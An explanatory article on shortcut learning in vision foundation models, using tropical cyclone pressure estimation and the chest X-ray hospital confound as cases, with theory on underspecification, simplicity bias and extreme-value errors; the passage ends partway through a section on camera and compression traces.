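# Shortcut learning in vision foundation models: telling learned physical structure from visual correlation

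## What it means to learn a physical system from images

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to learn a decision rule that works on familiar data but fails when conditions change. It matters in science because researchers now use large image models to estimate physical quantities, such as the pressure in a storm or the depth of a scene. A model can estimate such a quantity well from how things usually look, even in images from a new place or instrument. Ordinary test scores often do not show whether it has also learned the physical relations behind the image.

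One example of a physical system is a tropical cyclone, a rotating ocean storm also called a hurricane or typhoon. Meteorologists measure its strength partly by its minimum central pressure, which falls as the storm intensifies. Few instruments reach the centre, but infrared satellite images of the clouds provide a good deal of information about the storm. *CNN Profiler on Polar Coordinate Images for Tropical Cyclone Structure Analysis* (2020) describes a cyclone's structure as an eye at the low-pressure centre, a wall of deep cloud and strong wind around it, and spiral rainbands outside.

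Suppose a model estimates a storm's pressure from one infrared image. It might rely on the general look of the clouds, associating a ragged mass with a weak storm and a clean round eye with a strong one. Or it might rely on features that keep changing as the pressure changes, so that it gives different answers for storms at 905 and 915 hectopascals (hPa). The two approaches give similar estimates for most storms but different ones for the most extreme. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (Yao, Polesello et al., 2026) uses these two pressures as an illustration because the two storms look almost identical from above.

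An infrared image doesn't measure pressure directly, so a model has to infer it from appearance whether it has learned a shortcut or the physical structure. A shortcut uses a feature that tracks pressure over only part of its range, while learned physical structure tracks it over the full range.

### Training without physical labels

A vision foundation model is a large image or video network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Its central part, the encoder, turns an image or clip into a list of numbers called the representation. Developers train encoders in three main ways, none of which needs physical measurements.

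One way to learn from images is to match them with text. OpenAI's CLIP made this approach popular. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. As described in *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), the procedure compares every image in a batch of N with every one of their N texts. One encoder turns each image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another does the same for each text. Training raises the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, for the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. It therefore favors whatever image features help to tell one caption from another. A caption may well mention a hurricane, but it will rarely give the storm's central pressure. Google DeepMind's current models of this kind are the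 SigLIP 2 family, presented in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) as multilingual and better than their predecessor at locating things within an image.

Self-supervised image training does without the text. Meta's DINOv3 is the leading example. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, started from about 17 billion public Instagram images and selected 1,689 million of them for a balanced coverage of visual concepts, then added some smaller datasets. During training they cut each image into two large crops and eight small ones. The quantity to minimise in the main phase is

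L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 · L_DKoleo.

The first term falls when different crops of one image get matching outputs, the second when the network correctly fills in the representations of patches hidden during training, and the third when the representations in a batch spread out evenly. The largest model has 6.7 billion parameters and represents each image as 4,096 numbers. Masked autoencoders (MAE), an older, related method, learn by filling in missing pixels instead.

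Siméoni and colleagues also found that as training went on, their model kept getting better at naming the object in a picture, but after roughly 200,000 steps it began to get worse at marking out objects pixel by pixel. They fixed this by adding a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. This matters for scientific use because a representation can improve on one task while getting worse on another, and researchers will only notice if they test both.

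Video models learn by prediction. In *V-JEPA 2*, by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), also from Meta, the training procedure hides parts of a clip and the network predicts their representation, not their pixels. Write x for the clip with parts missing and y for the full clip. Training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁,

where E is the encoder, P is a small predictor network, and Δ marks the positions of the missing parts. Ē is a slowly moving average of past versions of the encoder, and sg means that the training step leaves this target side alone. The last two devices keep the network from the trivial solution in which every clip gets the same representation. The training data came to more than a million hours of video. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, extended the loss to the visible parts of the clip and to intermediate layers of the encoder, which gives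 more spatial detail.

Assran and colleagues see an advantage in predicting representations because the network can concentrate on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore what is not, such as the exact place of every leaf on a tree. For a physicist, this is also a risk. A small difference in the eye of a storm may be the detail that distinguishes two pressures, and nothing in the training ensures that the network keeps it.

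### Reading a quantity from a frozen encoder

The training loss says little about what the representation contains. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of surgical video that continues the V-JEPA training, points out that the loss can fall without the features becoming more useful for later tasks. The representation therefore has to be measured separately. Researchers freeze the encoder, meaning they leave its weights unchanged, and fit a small readout on its output.

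In the simplest case the readout is a linear probe, a weighted sum. The encoder turns image x into the representation z, and the estimate of the quantity is

ŷ = w · z + b.

A researcher runs the encoder over a set of images with known pressures, fits the weights w and the constant b to minimize the errors, and then measures the error on storms outside that set. Only w and b are fitted to pressure data; the encoder is already trained and stays frozen. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) calls probing frozen features the standard protocol and uses it to compare a new model with DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, which it treats as the leading models. Linear probes can perform well. Mur-Labadia and colleagues used one on V-JEPA 2.1 to estimate depth in the NYUv2 benchmark of indoor scenes with a root-mean-square error of 0.307, although the encoder's training objective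 contained no depth measurements.

Readouts vary widely in size. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) froze the largest DINOv3 model and trained a nonlinear head with about 2.1 million parameters on its 4,096 output numbers. Assran and colleagues used a four-layer network. The larger the readout, the harder it is to tell whether the encoder or the readout is responsible for the result. For this reason, Yao and colleagues use a linear readout in their main tests, though even a linear readout needs controls before its score means much.

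### State, cue and shortcut

Yao and colleagues describe the system behind an image by its physical state y, a set of quantities. For a storm, these are central pressure and maximum wind, and in other problems they may be mass or velocity. The state changes over time according to some law, ẏ = f(y), and an instrument turns it into an image, x = φ(y). The encoder and readout are then used to invert φ, estimating y from x. Where φ is nearly flat, the image barely changes when the state does, so the observation is close to saturation and recovering y is hard for any method.

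A structural invariant is a relation among physical quantities that holds in every condition under study. Conservation laws are the standard example, and the balance of forces in a cyclone is a looser one. The pressure gradient pushes air inward, and the centrifugal and Coriolis forces balance it. The Coriolis force weakens towards the equator, so a storm at low latitude needs faster winds to maintain the same pressure deficit, other things being equal. If a model's pressure and wind estimates violate this ordering, the model has failed to learn part of the physics of storms, even if each estimate looks accurate on its own.

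A regime is a range of physical conditions. Yao and colleagues call storms below 980 hPa intense and the rest moderate. Most storms in the archives are moderate, so an average error over all storms mostly reflects the error on moderate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error is 5 hPa on the 95% of images that show moderate storms and 25 hPa on the 5% that show intense storms. The average error is 6 hPa, which doesn't reveal the much larger error on intense storms.

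A cue is a feature of the image, visible or hidden, that correlates with the answer in the data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue and fails when that correlation no longer holds. The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who used it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to group older observations, including dataset bias and the "Clever Hans effect". In one of their examples, rats in a maze seemed to distinguish fine differences in colour but were smelling the paint.

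In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate them by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. All three rules also work on new pictures from the same source, so testing on those cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network fell to random guessing, which showed that it had used position.

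The moved shapes are an out-of-distribution test, a test on data that differ in some stated way from the training data. The type of difference determines which rules the test can expose. Shuffling the positions exposes the position rule but not the pixel-counting rule, which only a change of size would break. Geirhos and colleagues note that a model generalises to shifted data only if the features it selected are still there after the shift. A model can therefore pass an out-of-distribution test by relying on a cue that the shift left in place.

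### An early case: pneumonia and the hospital

Two years before the term "shortcut learning" existed, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reported a medical example that people still cite. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The team used convolutional networks, then the standard type for images, and retrained them on X-rays instead of freezing them.

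The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Within Mount Sinai it scored 0.805, compared with 0.802 for a network trained only on Mount Sinai images. Within the NIH it scored 0.733, compared with 0.750 for a network trained only on NIH images. Pooling the data did little to improve the recognition of pneumonia at either place. Much of the gain in the combined score probably came from identifying the hospital, since ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, scores 0.861.

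A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the field of view, but most parts of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

The preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* reports a test of whether networks exploit this, using training sets that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. With 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on the Indiana images. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 on the Indiana images. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is firm, but the difference between the two Indiana scores is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the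 intervals around those scores overlap.

### Readable, used, preserved

People discussing what a model "knows" tend to conflate three claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A quantity is readable if a readout can recover it from the representation. The information is then present, but predictions may not use it. For example, a representation of 4,096 numbers can encode the time of day, the make of the satellite and the latitude, while a pressure estimate made from it may use none of the three.

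A model uses a quantity if changing or removing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the prediction. Showing this requires an intervention on the image, the training data or the representation itself. Zech and colleagues' evidence that the hospital was readable came from a separate network, so it concerns the images and not the inside of the pneumonia model. Their evidence that the pneumonia model used the hospital came from intervening on the training data with engineered training sets. They were right to run both experiments, because a quantity can be readable from the images without the model using it.

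A relation is preserved across regimes if it holds, with the same readout and a similar error, in every range of conditions under study. The link between hospital and pneumonia was readable, and the model apparently used it, but it did not help predict pneumonia in Indiana. In the storm case, preservation would mean that one set of weights w works at both 1,000 hPa and 910 hPa. A good average score cannot establish that, and neither can a test on images from a new weather agency if both agencies mostly record moderate storms.

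Preservation does not imply use either. Pressure might be readable at every intensity while a storm-track forecast built on the same representation ignores it.

### When a correlate is good enough

All estimates from images rely on correlates, and some correlates are stable enough for practical use. *Tropical Cyclone Wind Field Diagnosis with Image-to-Image Models* (Ollier, 2026) presents two models that turn a single infrared frame and a few widely available storm parameters into a map of surface winds in under a second. They performed comparably to current methods and to winds derived from radar. A forecaster who wants a new wind map with every satellite image has good reason to be interested in such models, however they infer wind from cloud.

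Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and the X-ray case supports this. If the task were to rank a mixed set of NIH and Mount Sinai images by the chance of pneumonia, the hospital an image came from would be legitimate evidence. It is useless to a doctor at Mount Sinai, because all the patients there are at the same hospital. The model and its rule are the same in both cases, so whether the hospital is legitimate evidence depends on how the model is used.

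A claim that a model has learned a shortcut must therefore specify what the model is used for and the conditions under which its answers must hold. Yao and colleagues test frozen models on specific scientific questions. They do not claim that such models could never learn the physics, or that training for the task could not recover it. The models they tested transferred well across weather agencies but did poorly at distinguishing among the strongest storms. That may be acceptable for sorting an archive of ordinary storms, but not for telling 905 hPa from 915 hPa.

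## Theory: why models learn the cue, and why the failure shows in extremes

### Many rules fit the same data

At least three rules fitted the pictures of stars and moons equally well, and such ambiguity is common in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but may give very different answers on other kinds of data.

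Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at rate β and stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of infected people, I, changes as

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where S is the number of people still susceptible and N is the population. Early on nearly everyone is susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data therefore fix that difference and leave β and D themselves open. Take β = 0.3 with D = 10, or β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both give growth of 0.2 a day, but with D = 10 about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with D = 2 less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting started. A model that has seen mostly moderate storms is in much the same position.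 The data pin it down where they are plentiful, and its answers for extreme storms can depend on choices that nobody made deliberately.

The same thing happens with images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Large-scale pretraining did not remove the effect. Thirty copies of a bigger network shared one pretrained starting point and differed only in the final training stage, but the standard deviation of their scores was still 1.9 points on photographs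 with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves predictions on the training data. For example, doctors draw ink around skin lesions that worry them, so a network that uses the ink will score better as long as the ink is there. Retraining with a new seed should reproduce that fault. With underspecification, however, copies trained with different seeds behave differently, and there may be a sounder rule that a researcher could adopt without lowering the score.

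More data of the same kind cannot always show which feature will stay reliable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a proof that two causal models can produce identical training data and still differ in which feature that is. Choosing between them requires information from outside the data, such as an experiment on the images or knowledge of the physics. This is a good reason not to credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result, a rule that Geirhos and colleagues borrow from animal psychology, where it is called Morgan's canon.

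### Simple rules tend to win

When many rules fit the training data, standard training tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, and often stops there. Because of this simplicity bias, varying the random seed doesn't select among the rules anywhere close to evenly.

Testing this requires a definition of "simple". *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes. The simplest features need only one cut, while a feature on which two classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

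They then built images by stacking a simple half, a handwritten digit, on a complex half, a small photograph. Zeros always came with cars, and ones with trucks. It was nearly possible to identify the class from either half, and one network reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs. Yet after training on the stacked images, all four network types tested depended on the digit alone. Swapping in random photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits destroyed their accuracy.

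Relying on the digit might be harmless because it was a perfect guide, so Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that was less accurate than the complex ones. In a synthetic dataset, one coordinate gave the right answer 95% of the time with a single cut, while every other coordinate gave it 100% of the time but needed six cuts. The networks scored about 95% on new data and fell to 50% when the simple coordinate was scrambled. When trained without that coordinate, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. The networks therefore had the capacity and the data to learn a perfect rule, but standard training did not find it, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. Combining several networks did not help either.

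The result is about standard training and may not hold for other ways of finding a network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task with a method that treats the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as the most important features. It reports networks that do use the photograph.

### Predictive features and available features

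Counting cuts works for synthetic data but not for clouds. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes features more generally, by their predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the paper's terms, a shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the one a researcher wants the model to use.

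To vary predictivity and availability separately, they generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right less often, and they multiplied the shortcut's size to make it more available. They compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier. That classifier also uses a correlated feature to some extent, so only reliance beyond that level counts as bias. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, the networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in models with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

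In images, area works like size. When the team trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, in which each shape's colour indicated the class, the model relied too much on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. In photographs of birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on the mismatched photographs. Storm images may pose the same problem, because the overall shape and extent of the cloud span most of the frame, while the eye of an intense storm may occupy very few pixels.

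Hermann and colleagues also derive a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If feature i has size a_i and class separation μ_i, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a_i·μ_i. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 99% of the time has μ = 2.33. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.8 times as large as the other. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its strength.

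A harder problem is that researchers have not settled on a measure of availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several candidates from earlier work: whether a feature varies slowly across the input, whether a linear probe can read it before training starts, and whether it depends on a few directions of the input. Unless researchers choose a measure in advance, the explanation risks becoming circular, because they can call any feature available once a model turns out to use it.

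### A worked example

A case with two features shows how size and reliability interact. The label y is +1 or −1. A structural feature equals 0.1y, so it is always right but small. A cue c equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the other 5%, the conflict cases. The model is a weighted sum,

f = w_s · (0.1y) + w_c · c,

and training lowers the average of log(1 + exp(−y·f)) by gradient descent from zero weights.

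The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. That average is 0.1 for the structural feature and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the cue. The weight on the cue moves nine times as far, and because the cue is also ten times as large, it contributes ninety times as much to the output. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the general condition for a linear model of this kind: the cue leads if its size times (2α − 1) exceeds the size of the structural feature, where α is the share of cases in which the cue is right. With these sizes, the cue leads when α is above 55%.

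After many steps, the outcome depends on whether training includes any conflict cases. If it has none, both features separate the classes perfectly, and gradient descent tends towards the direction of the minimum-norm classifier, which has the smallest weights that give y·f ≥ 1 on every training example. The only constraint is 0.1w_s + w_c ≥ 1, and the smallest solution has w_c ≈ 0.99 and w_s ≈ 0.10. In a conflict case, y·f is then 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so the model gets every such case wrong. It still scores perfectly on the training set and on any test set without conflict cases.

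Putting the conflict cases back adds the constraint 0.1w_s − w_c ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are w_s = 10 and w_c = 0. This solution also maximises the margin between the classes, and it does not use the cue at all.

But getting there takes a long time. With 5% conflict cases and a step size of 1, the weight on the cue rises to about 2.8 within the first hundred steps, then slowly falls while the structural weight gradually increases. The model starts to get the conflict cases right only after about 2,400 steps. Until then its accuracy stays at 95%, and a researcher watching the score has no obvious reason to continue training.

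The example also helps to explain why Hermann and colleagues found so little bias in linear models. Alavi works out the final weights of a linear model when every feature is sometimes wrong. Each feature's weight is inversely proportional to its size, so size cancels and the feature's influence depends only on its reliability p, as log(p/(1 − p)). A structural feature that is right 99% of the time has an influence of 4.6, compared with 2.9 for a 95% cue, though two independent 95% cues would outweigh it with a combined influence of 5.9. When the features are always right in training, the data don't settle which one to use. Influence is then proportional to the square of the size, so the model favours the larger feature. It also does so when training stops early.

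### How many conflict cases are enough

The good result in the two-feature example disappears when noise is added to the inputs. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also used a perfect structural feature and a cue ten times its size, but they added 298 random numbers to each input. The cue was right in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. After training, the linear model fitted all of them, including the conflict cases. On new data, it scored about 90% where the cue was right and about 30% where it was wrong.

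This happens because the random numbers give the model another way to meet the constraints. It can use the cue for the 900 or so ordinary examples and memorise the remaining hundred through their random numbers, which takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the small structural feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution itself leans more on the cue when conflict cases are few enough, the cue is large enough and there are enough random numbers. Images have plenty of irrelevant detail to memorise, so the version with random numbers is probably closer to practice. Puli and colleagues also propose losses that discourage very large margins on easy examples. In their linear setting, these losses leave all the weight on the structural feature. That guarantee assumes a perfect feature exists, but an infrared image contains no perfect measurement of pressure.

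In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze a small nonlinear network. The true label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is informative alone. A third input is a simple cue that is wrong in a share λ of cases. They prove that the cue's weight grows exponentially at first. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples produce little training signal, and the true feature barely grows. If λ is small enough, accuracy tends towards 100% on cases where the cue is right and 0% on cases where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the true rule without the cue.

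With more conflict cases in their simulations, the network also learns the true rule, in a separate group of units, but keeps the cue. In an idealised version with a single unit, the true feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of conflict cases. This rate is 0.28 when 5% of cases conflict and 0.014, twenty times slower, when 0.1% do. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a related mechanism. Once a network has fully learned the cue, the ordinary examples contribute less to each update, so the conflict cases contribute relatively more, which can be enough to overcome the bias in a capable model.

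The training method may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) presents a theorem that updates on the whole dataset favour shortcuts, while noisier updates on small batches favour the core feature. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar also assume small-batch updates, and in their setting training still favours the cue when conflict cases are rare enough. The two theoretical models differ too much for the results to contradict each other directly, but small batches clearly do not always prevent shortcut learning.

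Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how much data a learner needs before it switches from a cue to the true rule. They treat learning as compression, so the learner prefers the rule that needs the fewest total bits to describe the rule and correct its errors on the training labels. A cue that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per label, on average. If the true rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue (an invented figure), the learner switches to it after about 35,000 examples. If the cue is right 99.9% of the time, the correction falls to 0.011 bits per label and the switch takes nearly 900,000 examples. If the cue is never wrong in training, the learner never switches. More data can also do harm on this account, because a learner with enough examples can pick up complicated cues that are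 just as unreliable as the simple ones.

All this theory concerns classifiers trained with labels, which differ from a frozen encoder trained without them. But the encoder's readout is exactly the kind of linear model in the worked example. If the representation contains a large direction for the general look of the clouds and a small one for the detail of the eye, the fit will favour the large one unless the data contain enough storms for which the two give different predictions. In a storm archive, those are mostly the intense storms, which are rare.

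### What identifiability theory promises

Another line of theory concerns when a representation must contain the true factors behind the data, such as a storm's pressure and wind speed. An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which any model that reaches the optimum of its training objective, with unlimited data, has a representation z that matches the vector of factors s up to some simple transformation. If the transformation is linear and invertible, then z = As, and a linear probe can recover every factor exactly by applying the inverse of A. The same probe would then work in every regime, and two storms with different pressures could never have the same representation.

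*Position* (2025), a paper on self-supervised learning, calls this strong kind of result absolute identifiability. Relative identifiability means only that two trained models have equivalent representations, which can be true of two encoders that both discard the detail of the eye.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves new results of the weaker kind. If a model's outputs are identifiable in this sense, as those of supervised classifiers and encoder–decoder models can be, its intermediate layers are nearly identifiable too, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation. Independent component analysis, a standard technique, can then leave only the order and signs of the components undetermined. This gives some reason to expect that separately trained models will resemble one another, but the components need not be physical quantities.

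Proofs of absolute identifiability commonly assume that the image determines the factors, so that no two states look the same. The storms at 905 and 915 hPa come close to violating this because they look nearly identical from above. Many proofs also require the factors to vary independently, or at least in enough different ways, but the physics of a storm ties pressure closely to wind. Another common assumption, unlimited data, is least realistic for the strongest storms. The theorems are useful mainly as a list of required conditions, a good part of which satellite images of storms don't meet.

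### Four causes of error in extremes

A model can do badly on extreme cases without having learned a shortcut, and at least four other causes produce similar-looking errors.

**Saturation** happens in the instrument. Suppose the intensity of a system is u and an image feature responds as

x = 1 − exp(−u/20),

with measurement noise of 0.01. An error of 0.01 in x becomes an error in u of 0.01 divided by the slope of the curve, which works out at 0.2·exp(u/20). At u = 20 that is about 0.5. At u = 100 it is about 30. Even this figure is only a rough guide, since at u = 100 the signal is 0.993 and the noise can easily push the reading above 1, where no value of u fits. The readings for u = 80 and u = 100 differ by 0.012, barely more than the noise. Averaging 100 readings with independent noise would reduce the error at u = 100 from about 30 to about 3, and a second instrument with a different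 response might do better still.

The most familiar reason the failure shows in extremes is that there are few examples of them. If storms that look alike differ in pressure by about 10 hPa, the average of 1,000 of them is uncertain by 0.3 hPa and the average of ten by about 3 hPa. The effective number of examples is often smaller than the number of images, because 300 consecutive images of three storms are much closer to three examples than to 300. Rare cases also have little influence on training, so a model may fit them badly even where they would be informative.

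**Shrinkage towards the mean** is less intuitive, because it affects even the best possible predictor. Suppose that pressure and the image feature are jointly normal, the mean pressure is 989 hPa and the feature explains 80% of the variance (R² = 0.8). The predictor with the smallest squared error then gives a storm of true pressure y an average prediction of

989 + 0.8 · (y − 989).

For a storm at 900 hPa, the model's average prediction is about 918 hPa, which underestimates the storm's strength by 18 hPa. Yet among all the storms for which the model predicts 918 hPa, the average true pressure is 918 hPa. Stretching the predictions can remove the bias at 900 hPa, but it raises the mean squared error over all storms by 25%. Whether to do this depends on whether accuracy matters more for the archive as a whole or for the most dangerous storms.

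*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) examines the form of this problem caused by noisy inputs. The size of the effect depends only on the ratio of the input noise to the natural spread of the input. If the noise is half the spread, the slope falls to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, as in the storm example. According to the paper, noisy labels and a shortage of extreme examples do not cause the effect. Measuring more storms with the same instrument would therefore not change the slope.

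Adding informative inputs helps. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) derives, under strong assumptions, a slope of A/(κ + A), where A is the sum of the squared feature strengths and κ reflects the noise. If one feature gives a slope of 0.8, ten equally strong ones give 0.976, and the average prediction for the 900 hPa storm improves from 918 to 902 hPa. An encoder that produces thousands of numbers may not bring the same improvement, because they all come from one image and add little if they share the same noise.

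In **representation collapse**, the encoder gives nearly the same representation to storms whose images differ. The training techniques that keep an encoder from giving every input the same representation do not prevent a local collapse, for example among very strong storms. Suppose storms at 905 and 915 hPa lie 0.01 apart in the representation. A linear probe then needs a weight vector of length at least 1,000 to predict pressures 10 hPa apart. If the viewing angle shifts the representation by 0.05 along the direction that separates the two storms, those weights turn the shift into a 50 hPa error. A well-fitted probe will therefore keep its weights small and predict about the same pressure for both storms.

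Simplicity bias could plausibly explain such collapse. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that networks represent easy features more strongly than hard ones, partly because of the order in which they learn them. Fine detail in a cyclone's eye may be a hard feature with a weak representation. Yao and colleagues measured whether this happens in practice, using cyclone images.

### Telling the causes apart

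Each of the four causes implies that a different change will reduce the error, so it is worth finding out which cause is responsible.

| Cause | Sign that points to it | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Images of strong and very strong cases differ by no more than the noise | Another instrument, or many independent readings |
| Few examples | Errors change a good deal when the researcher refits on a different sample of storms | More extreme cases, with the same instrument and encoder |
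| Shrinkage | Errors have opposite signs at the two ends of the range and grow in proportion to the distance from the mean | Less noisy or additional inputs |
| Representation collapse | Images differ clearly, but their representations do not | Another encoder, or further training of this one, on the same images |

Saturation and collapse are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in both cases the readout receives nearly the same numbers for different storms. The natural test is to train a new model directly on the images. If it can distinguish the strongest storms where the frozen encoder could not, the information was in the images and the encoder lost it. If it can't, the result is ambiguous, because the new model may have had too few intense storms to learn from.

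Without collecting data on new storms, researchers can test whether a shortage of examples explains the failure. They can remove storms from a well-covered range, such as 980 to 990 hPa, until it has as many independent storms as the extreme range, and then refit the model. If the error in the thinned range rises to about the level seen in the extremes, scarcity may be the whole explanation. If it stays much lower, something besides scarcity is raising the error in the extremes.

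The other causes can also produce shrinkage. When a reading saturates, the best guess is the average of all the cases that could have produced it, and most of those are less extreme than the strongest storm. Shrinkage at the strong end alone therefore doesn't identify the cause. The weakest storms are more informative, because noise of the same size everywhere should make them look too strong by a corresponding amount, whereas saturation at high intensity should not affect them.

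Reliance on a cue can be distinguished from all four because the errors depend on the cue as well as the pressure. A researcher can compare storms of the same pressure, some with the usual cloud pattern for that pressure and some without it. If the model relies on the pattern, it will do well on the typical storms and badly on the others, where its estimates will be shifted towards the pressure that normally goes with their clouds.

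## Experiments that plant, change or remove a visual cue

Comparing typical and atypical storms of the same pressure works only if the archive contains enough of both, and the atypical ones may differ in other ways too. Experimenters avoid these problems by planting a cue in the training images, or by changing or hiding one in the test images, while keeping everything else the same.

### Invisible traces of the camera

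Some of the easiest cues to plant are invisible to people. A digital photograph carries faint traces of the camera and of later processing, such as JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 frozen encoders keep these traces. They processed ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen settings, so the settings were unrelated to the content, and fitted linear probes to identify them. With the best encoders trained on image–text pairs, the probes identified the JPEG setting (six options), the amount of sharpening (three) and the amount of resizing (three) more than 80% of the time. Accuracy was generally lowest for self-supervised encoders.

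Testing for camera settings takes more care, because photographers choose them to suit the subject. A probe could predict a long lens from the presence of a bird, for example. The team therefore covered the central 90% of each photograph, which reduced object recognition to nearly chance, and used different photographers for training and testing. From the remaining border, most of the image–text encoders could still distinguish smartphones from other cameras with more than 70% accuracy (chance is 50%).

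To test whether this readable trace also affects answers, Ramos and colleagues used 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner by similarity. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but fell below 85% when they came from the same type as the query. The team could not establish what causes this sensitivity, but suspected that self-supervised encoders are less affected because their training alters the images so heavily.

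### Planting compression in ImageNet

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose in *Invisible Shortcuts* that the traces are shortcuts, because certain subjects tend to be photographed with certain camera settings. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so detecting the focal length gives a network a little information about the caption.

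They measure such links with Cramér's V,

V = √( χ² / (n(k − 1)) ),

where χ² is the usual statistic for comparing observed counts with those expected if two labels were unrelated, n is the number of images, and k is the number of categories of whichever label has fewer. V is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for a complete link. Between JPEG settings and object classes it is 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to processing and camera traces.

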